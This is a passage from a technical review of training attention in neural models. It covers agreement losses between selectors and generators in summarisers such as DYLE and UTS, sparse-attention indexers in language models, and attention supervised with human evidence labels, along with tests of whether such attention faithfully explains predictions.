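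Fabbri and colleagues had crowdworkers and three experts rate the same summaries. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to zero, which gives some reason to worry about crowd ratings. One summary that got full marks from every expert in every category averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd. These crowdworkers needed a good record on earlier tasks but were not tested with a trap summary, so the finding may not carry over fully to Hsu and colleagues' raters.

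The experts also rated Hsu and colleagues' model. When a system had several versions, Fabbri and colleagues used the one with the highest ROUGE-L, which for this model should be the version trained with the agreement loss.

| Summary | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer-generator | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
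| Hsu and colleagues | 3.60 | 4.96 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Human-written reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

The experts preferred the model to the pointer-generator in every category, which supports the crowd's verdict on that comparison. They also rated it above the human-written references, which is less surprising given that many references in this dataset are bullet points strung together, and some contain links or teasers for other stories.

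Factual consistency rose from 4.65 to 4.96, as one would hope from a system meant to prevent mistakes like the one about McDonald's and Panera Bread, but copying may account for much of the rise. Among all the rated systems, those that copied longer passages tended to score higher on factual consistency, and a baseline that just copies the first three sentences scores 4.98. That baseline, which uses no attention, also beats Hsu and colleagues' model in the other three categories.

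Neither set of ratings includes the model trained without the agreement loss, so the advantage over the pointer-generator could come from adding a selector, from training the two parts together or from the loss. The evidence for the loss's own effect on the finished summaries is the half-point gain in ROUGE-1 and the similar or smaller gains in the other two scores.

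## Two later summarisers: one helped by an agreement loss, one harmed

Hsu and colleagues' loss trains the attention and the selector together, and the selector can lower it just by giving more sentences high scores. In *DYLE*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prevented this with a loss that changes only the selector and makes its scores add up to a fixed total, so that raising some scores lowers others. Their summaries improved. In a later summariser for timelines, two levels of attention came to agree without an agreement loss, and adding one made the summaries worse.

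### Averaging predictions instead of vectors

DYLE summarises long texts. Mao and colleagues tested it mainly on US government reports (GovReport) and meeting transcripts (QMSum), which both average more than 9,000 words. Each QMSum summary answers a query about the meeting. DYLE divides the texts into snippets, which are sentences in a report and speakers' turns in a meeting. The selector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reads neighbouring snippets together with any query and gives each snippet one score. The 25 highest-scoring snippets go to the generator.

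The generator, built on the language model BART, reads each snippet separately. At every step it makes 25 predictions of the next word, one from each snippet, and gives each snippet a weight. The weights w_t sum to 1, and the final probability of a word is the weighted average of the predictions:

P(y_t) = Σ_x w_t(x) × P(y_t | x, earlier words)

These weights therefore average finished predictions, whereas ordinary attention weights average vectors that later layers still have to process. Mao and colleagues call the prediction weights dynamic because they change from word to word. They contrast them with the weights in a version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model passages from a search system. That version also averages predictions from several passages, but its weights stay the same throughout the text.

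### A loss that trains only the selector

A small change in the selector's scores usually leaves the same 25 snippets at the top, so the writing loss has no gradient to pass back to the selector. Mao and colleagues use two other losses to train it. The oracle loss relies on automatic labels from a greedy ROUGE search, much like Hsu and colleagues' labels. The consistency loss, which is their agreement loss, relies on the generator's weights. It averages them over the T words of the summary and takes the KL divergence from this average to β, the softmax of the selector's scores for the same snippets:

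L_con = KL( (1/T) Σ_t w_t ‖ β )

Suppose there are three snippets, the generator's average weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The loss is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.243 − 0.086 − 0.069 = 0.088

The derivative of this loss with respect to each score before softmax is β minus the generator's average, which is −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three snippets. Training therefore raises the first snippet's score and lowers the other two, whereas Hsu and colleagues' loss could only raise scores. Giving every snippet a high score does not reduce the loss, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves β unchanged.

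The agreement loss sends no gradient to the generator, which prevents another kind of empty agreement. If the loss trained both the generator and the selector, the generator could make its weights easier to match. Both distributions might drift to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the loss is zero and neither distribution distinguishes one snippet from another. In DYLE, only the writing loss trains the generator, and it rewards putting weight on the snippets that best predict the reference summary. The selector can therefore match the generator's weights only by learning which snippets the generator uses.

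But the selector will also copy the generator's mistakes. The loss compares only the snippets that the generator received, so it does not account for important sentences that the selector left out. Mao and colleagues reduce this risk with "hybrid training", in which the generator's input starts with the labelled snippets and the selector's highest-ranked snippets fill the remaining places.

Averaging over the summary hides disagreement at single words. If the generator writes ten words, six entirely from the first snippet, three from the second and one from the third, its average weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the loss is again 0.088. But the mean divergence from the selector, measured word by word, is 0.986. A generator that used the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every word would get 0.088 by both measures. The loss also stays the same if the generator takes every word from the wrong snippet,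 as long as each snippet's total weight is unchanged.

This does no harm when the loss trains only the selector. The word-by-word figure is 0.088 plus 0.898, where 0.898 is the mean divergence of the generator's weights from their own average. The selector doesn't affect that second term, so both versions of the loss would give the selector the same gradient. If the loss also trained the generator, the word-by-word version would push the generator to use the same weights for every word, which is a bad way to write a summary. However, a low consistency loss is weak evidence that the selector and generator agree about any particular word.

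### What the loss adds to DYLE's summaries

Mao and colleagues removed each part of the training in turn and measured the F1 scores of the finished summaries:

| Version | GovReport ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | QMSum ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61.01 | 28.83 | 57.82 | 34.42 | 9.71 | 30.10 |
| Without hybrid training | 60.89 | 28.28 | 57.31 | 31.77 | 8.33 | 28.37 |
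| Without consistency loss | 60.59 | 28.48 | 57.49 | 32.51 | 8.77 | 28.94 |
| Without oracle loss | 57.57 | 25.92 | 53.14 | 32.13 | 8.38 | 28.63 |

Removing the consistency loss lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.42 points on GovReport and 1.91 on QMSum, and lowers the other scores too. The loss never changes the generator directly, so its benefit must come through the choice of snippets, either at test time or in the generator's training input. Hsu and colleagues' results don't support the same inference, because their loss trained both the selector and the generator.

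The size of the benefit is less certain, because Mao and colleagues give one score for each version, without confidence intervals. When they increased the number of snippets from 10 to 25, scores rose steadily on GovReport but not on QMSum, where ROUGE-1 was 33.30 with 10 snippets, 31.78 with 15, 33.10 with 20 and 34.42 with 25. If QMSum scores can fall by 1.5 points and recover for no obvious reason, some of the 1.91-point benefit may be due to chance.

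The loss also leaves most of the selector's errors uncorrected. When Mao and colleagues gave the generator the labelled snippets at test time, ROUGE-1 reached 68.02 on GovReport and 39.80 on QMSum. The consistency loss closes about 6 per cent of the gap between the score without it and the score with labelled snippets on GovReport, and about 26 per cent on QMSum.

Without the oracle loss, the selector learns only from the generator's weights. On GovReport this works worse than learning only from the labels (57.57 against 60.59), while on QMSum the two are close (32.13 against 32.51). Using both works best on both datasets. Mao and colleagues suggest that combining them helps because the greedy search overlooks some useful snippets. That seems plausible, since the search is unlikely to add a second snippet that repeats the wording of the first, even if the second would also have helped the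 generator. But they did not measure the selected snippets with and without the consistency loss, so their evidence that the selector itself improved comes from the finished summaries.

### Are DYLE's weights an explanation?

Mao and colleagues argue that the dynamic weights make DYLE more interpretable than earlier systems. As evidence, they plot the weights with the words of the summary along one axis and the snippets along the other. For DYLE's own summaries, the plots show dark stretches where one snippet has a high weight for many words in a row. For a random summary of another text, the weights are spread evenly. This control is useful because it shows that the weights depend on whether the summary matches the snippets, but it doesn't show that the heavily weighted snippets determined the words.

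The design does remove some of the usual obstacles. The generator reads each snippet separately, so one snippet's text cannot leak into another's vectors. If the earlier words stay the same, removing a snippet also has exactly the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others. We can therefore work out what a removal would do. In this invented example, the next word of the summary is "budget":

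| Snippet | Weight | Probability of "budget" from this snippet | Weight × probability | Final probability without this snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The final probability of "budget" is 0.39. A plot of the weights would shade snippet A darkest, even though removing A makes "budget" more likely. Multiplying each snippet's weight by its probability for "budget" correctly identifies B as the main contributor, with 82 per cent of the total. DYLE already computes both numbers, so plotting their product would take almost no extra work, but Mao and colleagues plot only the weights.

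Even the product doesn't account for the words already written, which affect every prediction and may have come from other snippets. After "House of", all 25 predictions might favour "Representatives", so the way the generator distributes its weights would hardly affect the result.

### Agreement that arises without a loss

The timeline summariser, UTS, comes from *Follow the Timeline! Generating Abstractive and Extractive Timeline Summary in Chronological Order*, by Xiuying Chen, Mingzhe Li and colleagues. It summarises a series of dated events, such as the stages of a celebrity's career, and has to keep them in order without confusing them. It is meant to prevent mistakes such as saying Michael Jackson was born in "Gary, California", which combines his birthplace in Indiana with his later home.

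UTS has a generator that writes a summary and an extractor that picks whole sentences. For each new word, the generator computes word-level attention over the text and separate attention weights over the events, then multiplies each word's weight by the weight of its event. Hsu and colleagues also multiplied word-level attention by sentence scores, but those scores stayed fixed for the whole summary, whereas the event weights in UTS can change as the summary moves from one event to the next.

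Chen and colleagues did not train word-level and event-level attention to agree, but they measured agreement with a version of Hsu and colleagues' loss, which fell from about 5.3 to 2.1. Sharper word attention probably doesn't explain the whole fall. UTS is set up for eight events. If each event kept a weight of 1/8 and the measure averaged over the top three words, as the original loss does, it could not fall below ln 24, or about 3.18. To reach 2.1, the events containing those words would need a typical weight of at least 0.37, about three times an equal share. If the measure used only the top word, sharp word attention with equal event weights could bring it down to 2.08. But Chen and colleagues' description mentions several words, so real agreement is the more likely explanation.

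The multiplication may produce this agreement. A word contributes much to the average only if its own weight and its event's weight are both high, so when the summary requires a name from the third event, the writing loss pushes both weights up. Disagreement also weakens the signal that reaches the output layer, because the formula doesn't rescale the products to sum to 1. With two events, the products sum to 0.68 if both levels give 0.8 to the same event, but only 0.32 if they give it to different events.

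Chen and colleagues give no scores for the version of UTS that trained on this measure and did worse, so we don't know how large the harm was or whether a smaller weight on the loss would have avoided it. They don't explain the harm either, and the two explanations here are conjectures. The writing loss may have already produced as much agreement as the summaries needed, in which case the extra loss mainly made the attention too sharp. Or the harm may come from the generator's other use of the event weights, which is to average vectors that represent whole events. This average goes directly to the output layer, so an event could be useful background for the next word even when none of its own words deserve attention. The extra loss would penalise the generator for giving weight to such an event.

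### The other agreement loss in the same system

UTS trains with a different agreement loss, which Chen and colleagues call the time-aware inconsistency loss. It connects the generator's event attention with the extractor's attention over sentences and does not include the generator's word-level attention.

The generator updates its event attention with every word, while the extractor updates its sentence attention only with every sentence it picks. A small convolutional network therefore converts the sequence of event weights into one set for each selected sentence, and every sentence in the text receives the weight of its event. For the three sentences with the most attention from the extractor, the loss multiplies each sentence's attention by its event's weight, averages the products and takes the negative logarithm. This loss trains both the generator and the extractor. Like Hsu and colleagues,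 Chen and colleagues keep the original losses of both parts to prevent a degenerate solution.

This loss fell from about 4.0 to 2.5 during training. That is less surprising than the fall in the other measure, because the model was trained to lower this loss. The convolutional network may also have contributed. The paper mentions no limit on the size of the network's output, so the network could lower the loss by producing larger numbers, even if neither kind of attention changed.

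To test whether the two parts help each other, Chen and colleagues trained each one alone on the celebrity timelines:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, trained with the extractor | 41.56 | 23.95 | 39.18 |
| Generator, trained alone | 39.58 | 22.54 | 37.55 |
| Extractor, trained with the generator | 34.81 | 22.26 | 32.03 |
| Extractor, trained alone | 33.78 | 21.09 | 29.03 |

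Joint training adds 1.98 points of ROUGE-1 for the generator and 1.03 for the extractor, with confidence intervals of at most ±0.24. Chen and colleagues say that the two parts interact only through the time-aware loss. If so, these gains also estimate what the loss contributes. Training both parts without the loss would have tested this more directly, but the paper reports no such version. Chen and colleagues give no corresponding comparison for the loss between words and events, and remark only that it made UTS worse.

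Chen and colleagues think joint training helps the extractor partly by correcting errors in its automatic labels. Mao and colleagues explain DYLE's gain in much the same way.

### What might separate the cases

UTS is therefore not simply a system that an agreement loss harmed, since one such loss harmed it and another seems to have helped. Here are the four losses side by side:

| Loss | What it trains | How else the two sides are linked | Effect on ROUGE-1 |
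|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Selector and generator | Model multiplies their weights | +0.49 |
| DYLE, consistency loss | Selector only | No other gradient between them | +0.42 and +1.91 |
| UTS, words and events | Two attention levels in the generator | Model multiplies their weights | Worse, by an unknown amount |
| UTS, time-aware loss | Generator and extractor | No other link reported | +1.98 and +1.03 |

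Training in one direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the time-aware loss trains both sides and summaries were still better with it. The formula doesn't explain the difference either, because both UTS losses and the loss of Hsu and colleagues reward large products of weights.

The other links fit the results better. In DYLE, and apparently between the two halves of UTS, the agreement loss is the only way for one part to learn from the other's weights. Between the words and events of UTS, the writing loss already trains both levels through their product, so an agreement loss has little to add. Hsu and colleagues' model also multiplies its two levels, but its sentence scores stay fixed as the summary is written. Without the loss, about a fifth of its steps remained inconsistent, so the loss had something to correct. This account is conjecture based on four losses in three systems,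 and one of the four results has no number. A simple test would be to add the words-and-events loss to UTS at several strengths and compare the summaries.

### One-way and two-way losses in language models

Recent language models use losses much like DYLE's, though mainly to save computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds a lightweight selector that picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, and the main attention uses only those.

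DeepSeek-AI trains the selector with a KL loss. For each token, it adds up the main attention over all heads, rescales the result to sum to 1 and trains the selector's distribution to match it. At first only the selector trains. Then both parts train, the selector only on the KL loss and the main model only on next-token prediction. The design is one-way like DYLE's, but it compares the distributions token by token instead of averaging over a whole summary. In the later stage it also shares a limitation with DYLE, because it compares only the tokens that the selector picked. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the same two-stage training, and *LatentIndex* (2026) also prevents the selector's loss from updating the main model.

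In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested training without this separation. Their selector picks blocks of 128 tokens and reads the same vectors as the main attention, so the KL loss changes those vectors, and through them the main attention, unless the designers stop the gradient there. In a 10-billion-parameter model, a strong KL loss without the stop sometimes produced sudden large gradients that ruined training within a few hundred steps. With a weaker loss, training was stable, but scores on ordinary short-text benchmarks gradually declined. Stopping the gradient fixed both problems.

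Lai and colleagues think the scores declined because the main model was lowering the loss by simplifying its own attention, without the selector improving. A one-way loss should prevent this kind of empty agreement. Their experiment is good evidence that the two-way version did harm, but weaker evidence for why. They compare training curves and benchmark scores with and without the stop, but not the attention itself. An extra loss could also have disturbed the shared vectors in some other way.

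Another of their experiments fits the conjecture about missing links. They gave the selector its own attention output so that it could learn from next-token prediction without the KL loss. That model did well on short texts but was poor at finding information in long ones, and adding the KL loss improved its retrieval from long texts. Next-token prediction had given the selector little direct training in choosing the relevant blocks.

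A selector that matches attention also reproduces attention's peculiarities. Lai and colleagues' selector learned to favour the first block of the text in every layer and head, although it wasn't forced to. The first token in that block is an attention sink, so a list of the selected blocks would include the opening of almost every text, whether or not it mattered for the answer.

A one-way loss also depends on the quality of the attention it copies, as Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, found for retrieval-augmented generation. Their system has a retriever, which searches Wikipedia for five documents, and a reader, which uses them to answer a question. A KL loss trains the retriever to rank the documents as the reader's attention does, after multiplying each token's attention by the length of its value vector. The reader was Falcon-1b, a small language model, either as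 released or after training on the task. The table shows how often the retrieved documents contained an answer, on two sets of questions:

| Retriever | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from attention | 0.391 | 0.516 |
| After learning from the untuned reader | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| After learning from the tuned reader | 0.645 | 0.643 |

Learning from the untuned reader left the retriever almost useless, while learning from the tuned one improved it greatly. In the tuned readers, the tokens most similar to the answer received more attention. On NaturalQuestions, the average attention to the 5 per cent of tokens closest to the answer was 0.066 in the successful system and 0.017 in the failed one. The released reader started at 0.039, so its attention to these tokens fell during the failed training.

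Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reader's attention is decisive. The failure may also have reinforced itself, since a worse retriever gives the reader documents with less useful text to attend to. They don't report how closely the retriever matched the reader, so the failure might have come from unstable training instead of the retriever learning to match poor attention. DYLE's selector has some protection against either problem, because it also learns from labels that don't depend on the generator.

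## Attention trained to match labelled evidence sentences

Some datasets label the sentences that people considered evidence for the right answer. Training attention to match these labels gives it a fixed target, whereas a loss that only rewards agreement between word-level and sentence-level attention can be low even when both focus on the wrong sentences. But a model can learn to attend to the sentences annotators chose and still base its answer on something else.

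### Evidence for scientific claims

*Abstract, Rationale, Stance* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that checks scientific claims. It finds relevant abstracts, selects the sentences that serve as evidence and predicts whether they support or refute the claim. One language model encodes the claim, title and abstract together, and three modules use the resulting vectors.

The retrieval module uses hierarchical attention like Yang and colleagues', so every sentence gets an attention weight. The selector gives each sentence a separate probability of being evidence, and learns this from human labels. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that retrieval should attend to the sentences that the selector picks, so they penalise differences between the two. With a_i for the attention on sentence i and β_i for the selector's probability, the penalty is

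D(p, q) = −Σ_i [ p_i ln q_i + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − q_i) ]

L = D(a, β) + D(β, a)

The labels therefore influence the attention indirectly, through the selector. The second term in the brackets penalizes a high β for a sentence with little attention. The model can't lower this loss by raising every score, as it can with Hsu and colleagues' loss.

The penalty that Zhang and colleagues call a symmetric divergence isn't zero when the two numbers are equal. A sentence adds 0.65 when both numbers are 0.9 and 1.39 when both are 0.5, so the penalty is also lower when the numbers are near 0 or 1.

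The penalty has a further problem when an abstract contains several evidence sentences. The attention weights sum to 1, so two evidence sentences with equal attention can have at most 0.5 each, while the selector should give both a probability near 1. For a sentence with an attention weight of 0.5, the penalty is 1.90 if the selector's probability β is 0.9 but only 1.39 if β is 0.5, so it pushes β towards 0.5 even though the sentence is labelled as evidence. This situation is common in SciFact, the dataset that *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced, where 443 of the 995 pairs of a claim and an evidence abstract have more than one separate piece of evidence. The selector's own loss counteracts the penalty. In the version with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, that loss has a weight of 12.0, compared with 1.9 for the penalty.

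SciFact has 5,183 papers and 1,109 claims with public labels. Zhang and colleagues trained on 809 of the claims and tested on the other 300. These are the F1 scores for finding evidence sentences and for judging whole abstracts, where the verdict is whether the abstract supports or refutes the claim:

| Language model | Penalty | Sentences | Sentences, with correct verdict | Abstracts, with correct verdict | Abstracts, with correct verdict and evidence |
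|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | No | 65.3 | 55.1 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| BioBERT | Yes | 66.2 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | No | 62.9 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 62.0 | 50.7 | 60.8 | 55.7 |

The penalty helps with BioBERT, though the gain is small in absolute terms, and makes little difference with RoBERTa. The published precision and recall imply that the BioBERT system judged 125 of 209 abstracts correctly with the penalty and 120 without it. The penalty may not account for all five extra abstracts, because Zhang and colleagues also tuned the weights of the other losses separately for the two versions. The weight on the verdict loss, for example, was 4.7 without the penalty and 1.1 with it.

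The paper's evidence for interpretability is a single example, in which a labelled sentence has an attention weight of 0.161 and a background sentence has 0.075. The paper does not test the effect of removing either sentence. These weights come from the retrieval module, so at best they explain why the system considered the abstract relevant. A separate module with its own attention produces the verdict, using only the selected sentences.

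### Adding up attention within a sentence

In *DREEAM* (2023), Ma, Wang and Okazaki trained attention directly on evidence labels. Their task is to find relations between people, places and things named in documents from *DocRED* (2019), a collection of Wikipedia texts with labels for the relations and their supporting sentences. One text describes an episode of the sitcom *Blackadder*. A reader needs the text's first two sentences, which name the series and introduce the "fictitious" Prince Edmund, to see that he is a character in it.

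The labels mark whole sentences, but the model's attention is over words, so Ma and colleagues add up the attention within each sentence. They start with the encoder's attention weights, averaged over all heads in the last three layers. For each of the two entities, they average the attention from the places where the document mentions it. If a_j and b_j are the resulting weights on word j, the combined weight is

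q_j = a_j b_j / Σ_k a_k b_k

A word therefore needs attention from both entities to score highly. The model uses q to average the word vectors into a context vector for the pair. Here is an invented document of six words in three sentences:

| Word | Sentence | Attention from first entity | Attention from second entity | Product | Combined weight q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
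| 2 | A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The sentence sums p are 0.55 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.35 for C. If the annotators marked A and B as evidence, the target v is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the loss is the KL divergence from v to p:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.10) = 0.757

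Moving the sums to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would lower the loss to 0.053. The printed formula starts with a minus sign, but the text describes minimising the divergence. Ma and colleagues add this loss to the relation loss with a weight of 0.1 for BERT and 0.05 for RoBERTa.

After training, the model returns every sentence whose sum exceeds 0.2 as evidence. In the example, the same threshold would wrongly pick C and miss B before training, but would pick A and B afterwards. Earlier systems used a separate classifier to find evidence. DREEAM reuses attention that the model already computes, and needs about a quarter of the memory.

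The loss depends only on each sentence's total attention weight, so it would be the same if all of A's weight were on its full stop. In Ma and colleagues' heatmaps, which cover only two documents, attention tended to go to full stops before training. Afterwards it moved towards useful words such as "fictitious", although the sentence labels don't identify those words.

Adding up the word weights also favours long sentences, because evenly spread attention gives a 30-word sentence ten times as much as a 3-word one. Averaging them favours short sentences. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026), which averages the weights in each passage, notes that this dilutes strong attention in long passages and can overrate short, irrelevant ones. For example, a 30-word passage with 0.30 of the attention averages 0.01 per word, while a 3-word passage with 0.06 averages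 0.02.

If two entities are connected by several relations, Ma and colleagues merge the evidence for all of them into one target, so the model returns the same sentences for each relation.

### Using documents without evidence labels

DocRED has 3,053 training documents labelled by humans and another 101,873 in which software labelled the relations by matching the text to a database. The larger set has no evidence labels, so Ma and colleagues train a teacher model on the human-labelled documents and use it to compute q for every pair of entities in the larger set. A student model then learns to reproduce the teacher's weight for each word while also learning the automatic relation labels, and finally trains on the human-labelled documents.

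They tested the evidence loss at each stage. These are average F1 scores over five runs with BERT on the development documents:

| Training documents | Where the evidence loss applies | Relations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled only | Nowhere | 61.01 | 42.79 |
| Human-labelled only | Human-labelled | 61.42 | 52.08 |
| Both sets | Nowhere | 63.82 | 47.13 |
| Both sets | Human-labelled | 63.77 | 53.72 |
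| Both sets | Automatically labelled | 65.50 | 55.27 |
| Both sets | Both | 65.30 | 55.68 |

Attention finds many of the labelled sentences even without the evidence loss. On the human-labelled documents alone, the loss raises the evidence score by more than nine points but the relation score by only 0.41. The relation gain could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.20.

The third and fourth rows are the most informative about explanations. Adding the evidence loss in the final stage raises the evidence score by 6.6 points, so the attention matches what people consider evidence much more closely. The relation score does not change, so the model is no better at the task.

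Relation scores rise by 1.7 points when the student copies the teacher's attention weights on the larger set. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the evidence knowledge in those weights. That may be right, but copying detailed word-level attention from a trained model could help even if the teacher had never seen evidence labels. A comparison with a teacher trained only on relations would have helped separate these explanations.

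The final system also builds a shortened document from the evidence sentences it finds, processes it separately and combines the resulting relation scores with those from the full document. This raises the student's relation score from 65.30 to 65.83. The procedure is close to a sufficiency test, but Ma and colleagues report only the combined score, not the score on the shortened documents alone. They also did not test the model with the evidence sentences removed.

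### Removing what the annotators marked

DREEAM's relation classifier receives a vector for each entity as well as the context vector, which depends on the trained attention. If the entities' names are enough to guess the relation, the context vector could draw on exactly the right sentences and still hardly affect the answer.

Closely related models do seem to rely on names. Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, had annotators mark the individual words they relied on for the relations in 699 DocRED documents. They then masked these words and counted how often a model still predicted the same relation. In separate tests, they masked the entities' names. They didn't test DREEAM, but they tested ATLOP, the model it extends, and EIDER, which learns from the same evidence labels through a separate classifier. Both used RoBERTa:

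| Model | Learns from evidence labels | Relations still predicted without the evidence words | Relation F1, full text | Relation F1, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP | No | 83.0% | 63.18 | 27.29 |
| EIDER | Yes | 85.4% | 64.28 | 35.45 |

EIDER depends somewhat less on names than ATLOP, but removing the evidence words changes its predictions no more often than it changes ATLOP's. For all six models in the study, at least 79 per cent of predicted relations stayed the same after this removal. Given only the names of the two entities, models reached an F1 of 53, about 85 per cent of their normal score. Predictions based on names alone can be correct because a pretrained model may already have learned how two famous names are connected.

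Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from human evidence is essential for making these models robust. EIDER's results with masked names partly support this conclusion, but its results with masked evidence do not, because a model that had learned to use the evidence should have changed its predictions more often when the evidence was masked.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for the same gap in text classifiers without removing anything. They trained a transformer's top-layer attention to match the words that people had marked in film reviews, then compared it with other ways of measuring each word's contribution. They scored each measure by AUC, the chance that it ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so 50 per cent is random. After training, the AUC rose from 35.6 to 78.6 per cent for the attention itself,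 but only from 59.0 to 64.5 for ALTI, which follows contributions through all the layers. It stayed at about 58.5 for DecompX, another such method.

Ferreira and colleagues infer that the model was "hacking" the loss by changing the top layer while the lower layers worked much as before. They raised the other measures too when they trained attention rollout instead of top-layer attention and forced the loss to stay low. DecompX then reached 76.9, but F1 on the original task fell from 94.4 to 91.1, which suggests that the classifier needed more than the marked words.

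*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that explanations resembling human choices may not be sufficient or comprehensive. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that human judges preferred explanations from attention trained on human-marked evidence, but such preferences measure plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

Human labels also do not reliably make classifiers more accurate. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four small language models on human-marked words. Average F1 improved in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as expected if the loss had no effect. BERT improved more consistently, and it gained 14 per cent at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data.

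In fact-checking, removal tests check whether a model detects that it no longer has enough evidence. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues deleted parts of the evidence and found that models detected a missing date 63 per cent of the time, but a missing adverbial phrase only 21 per cent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), language models received only evidence written for other claims. One with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and one with 27 billion on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, so the models may have relied on facts learned in training or on the wording of the claims. None of the models in either paper had attention trained on evidence labels, so the results show how much models can rely on something other than the evidence, but not whether such training reduces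 that reliance.

### Recent training on labelled passages and image regions

Language models that answer questions from retrieved documents often receive irrelevant ones. *AttnComp* (2025) describes a filter that removes them. The filter uses attention heads taken from a language model and fine-tuned on relevance labels, which software derives from questions and their known answers. When every document is irrelevant, the training directs attention to the instruction instead, an alternative that Zhang and colleagues' penalty does not provide.

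*UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) trains a separate component, rather than attention, on human-marked evidence. The component matched the labelled sentences much more closely than the encoder's average attention did. The paper also compares this component with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2, which is fitted to the measured effects of removing text instead of to labels.

The most direct removal test of trained attention comes from models that answer questions about images. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, automatically mark the image regions that support the answer. During reinforcement learning, an extra KL loss pulls the attention in one layer, averaged over its heads, towards those regions. The loss applies only when the model's answer is correct. They call the method EASE and compare it with DAPO, the same kind of training without the attention loss.

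Hu and colleagues masked the marked region in 1,000 new examples, or a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. In a second test, they left the picture intact and blocked attention to the marked region in the trained layer. The control blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Training | Nothing removed | Evidence removed | Control | Control minus evidence |
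|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | DAPO | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 53.8 |
| Masking | EASE | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Blocking attention | DAPO | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| Blocking attention | EASE | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 6.1 |

The masking results are good evidence that EASE made the model rely more on the marked regions. With those regions masked, the EASE model scored 10.9 per cent, slightly below the 12.5 per cent it scored with no image at all, while the DAPO model could still extract some useful information from the rest of the image. Accuracy also depended on which regions were labelled. When Hu and colleagues placed the target regions at random, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell to 76.2, below the 79.6 that DAPO reached without any attention loss.

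The attention map only partly explains the model's answers. Blocking attention to the evidence in the trained layer lowered the EASE model's score by only 7.9 points, compared with 71.4 for masking the evidence itself, so most of the information must have reached the answer by other routes. Hu and colleagues also say that the layer does not give a complete causal account of how the model uses the image.

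*Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) selects individual heads instead of averaging over a layer. The researchers ranked 128 heads of Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, by their attention to labelled image regions. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. They then trained the top ten to attend more to the labelled region than to a background area of equal size, but only at words where the model's reasoning states a visual fact. If a head gives 0.03 of its attention to the labelled region and 0.01 to the background area, the region's share of that attention is 0.75 and the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. The loss excludes attention to everything else, so a head can't lower it just by attending more to the whole image.

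Supervising these heads in the first stage of training raised final accuracy by 1.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 2.9) over otherwise identical training. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the full method also beat EASE by 3.0 points. Their choice of heads has better support than EASE's choice of a layer average, because they first checked that the model depended on those heads. But they checked this by switching the heads off in the original model, so the test doesn't measure how much the trained model relies on them.

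## Testing whether trained attention becomes more faithful

Hu and colleagues used a masking test to compare a model trained with an attention loss to one trained without it. Several studies of text models have made similar comparisons to test whether a change in training makes attention a more faithful explanation of the model.

### Vectors that point the same way

An attention weight matters little if the vectors it averages are nearly the same. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues argue in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that this is a likely reason attention in recurrent models explains so little.

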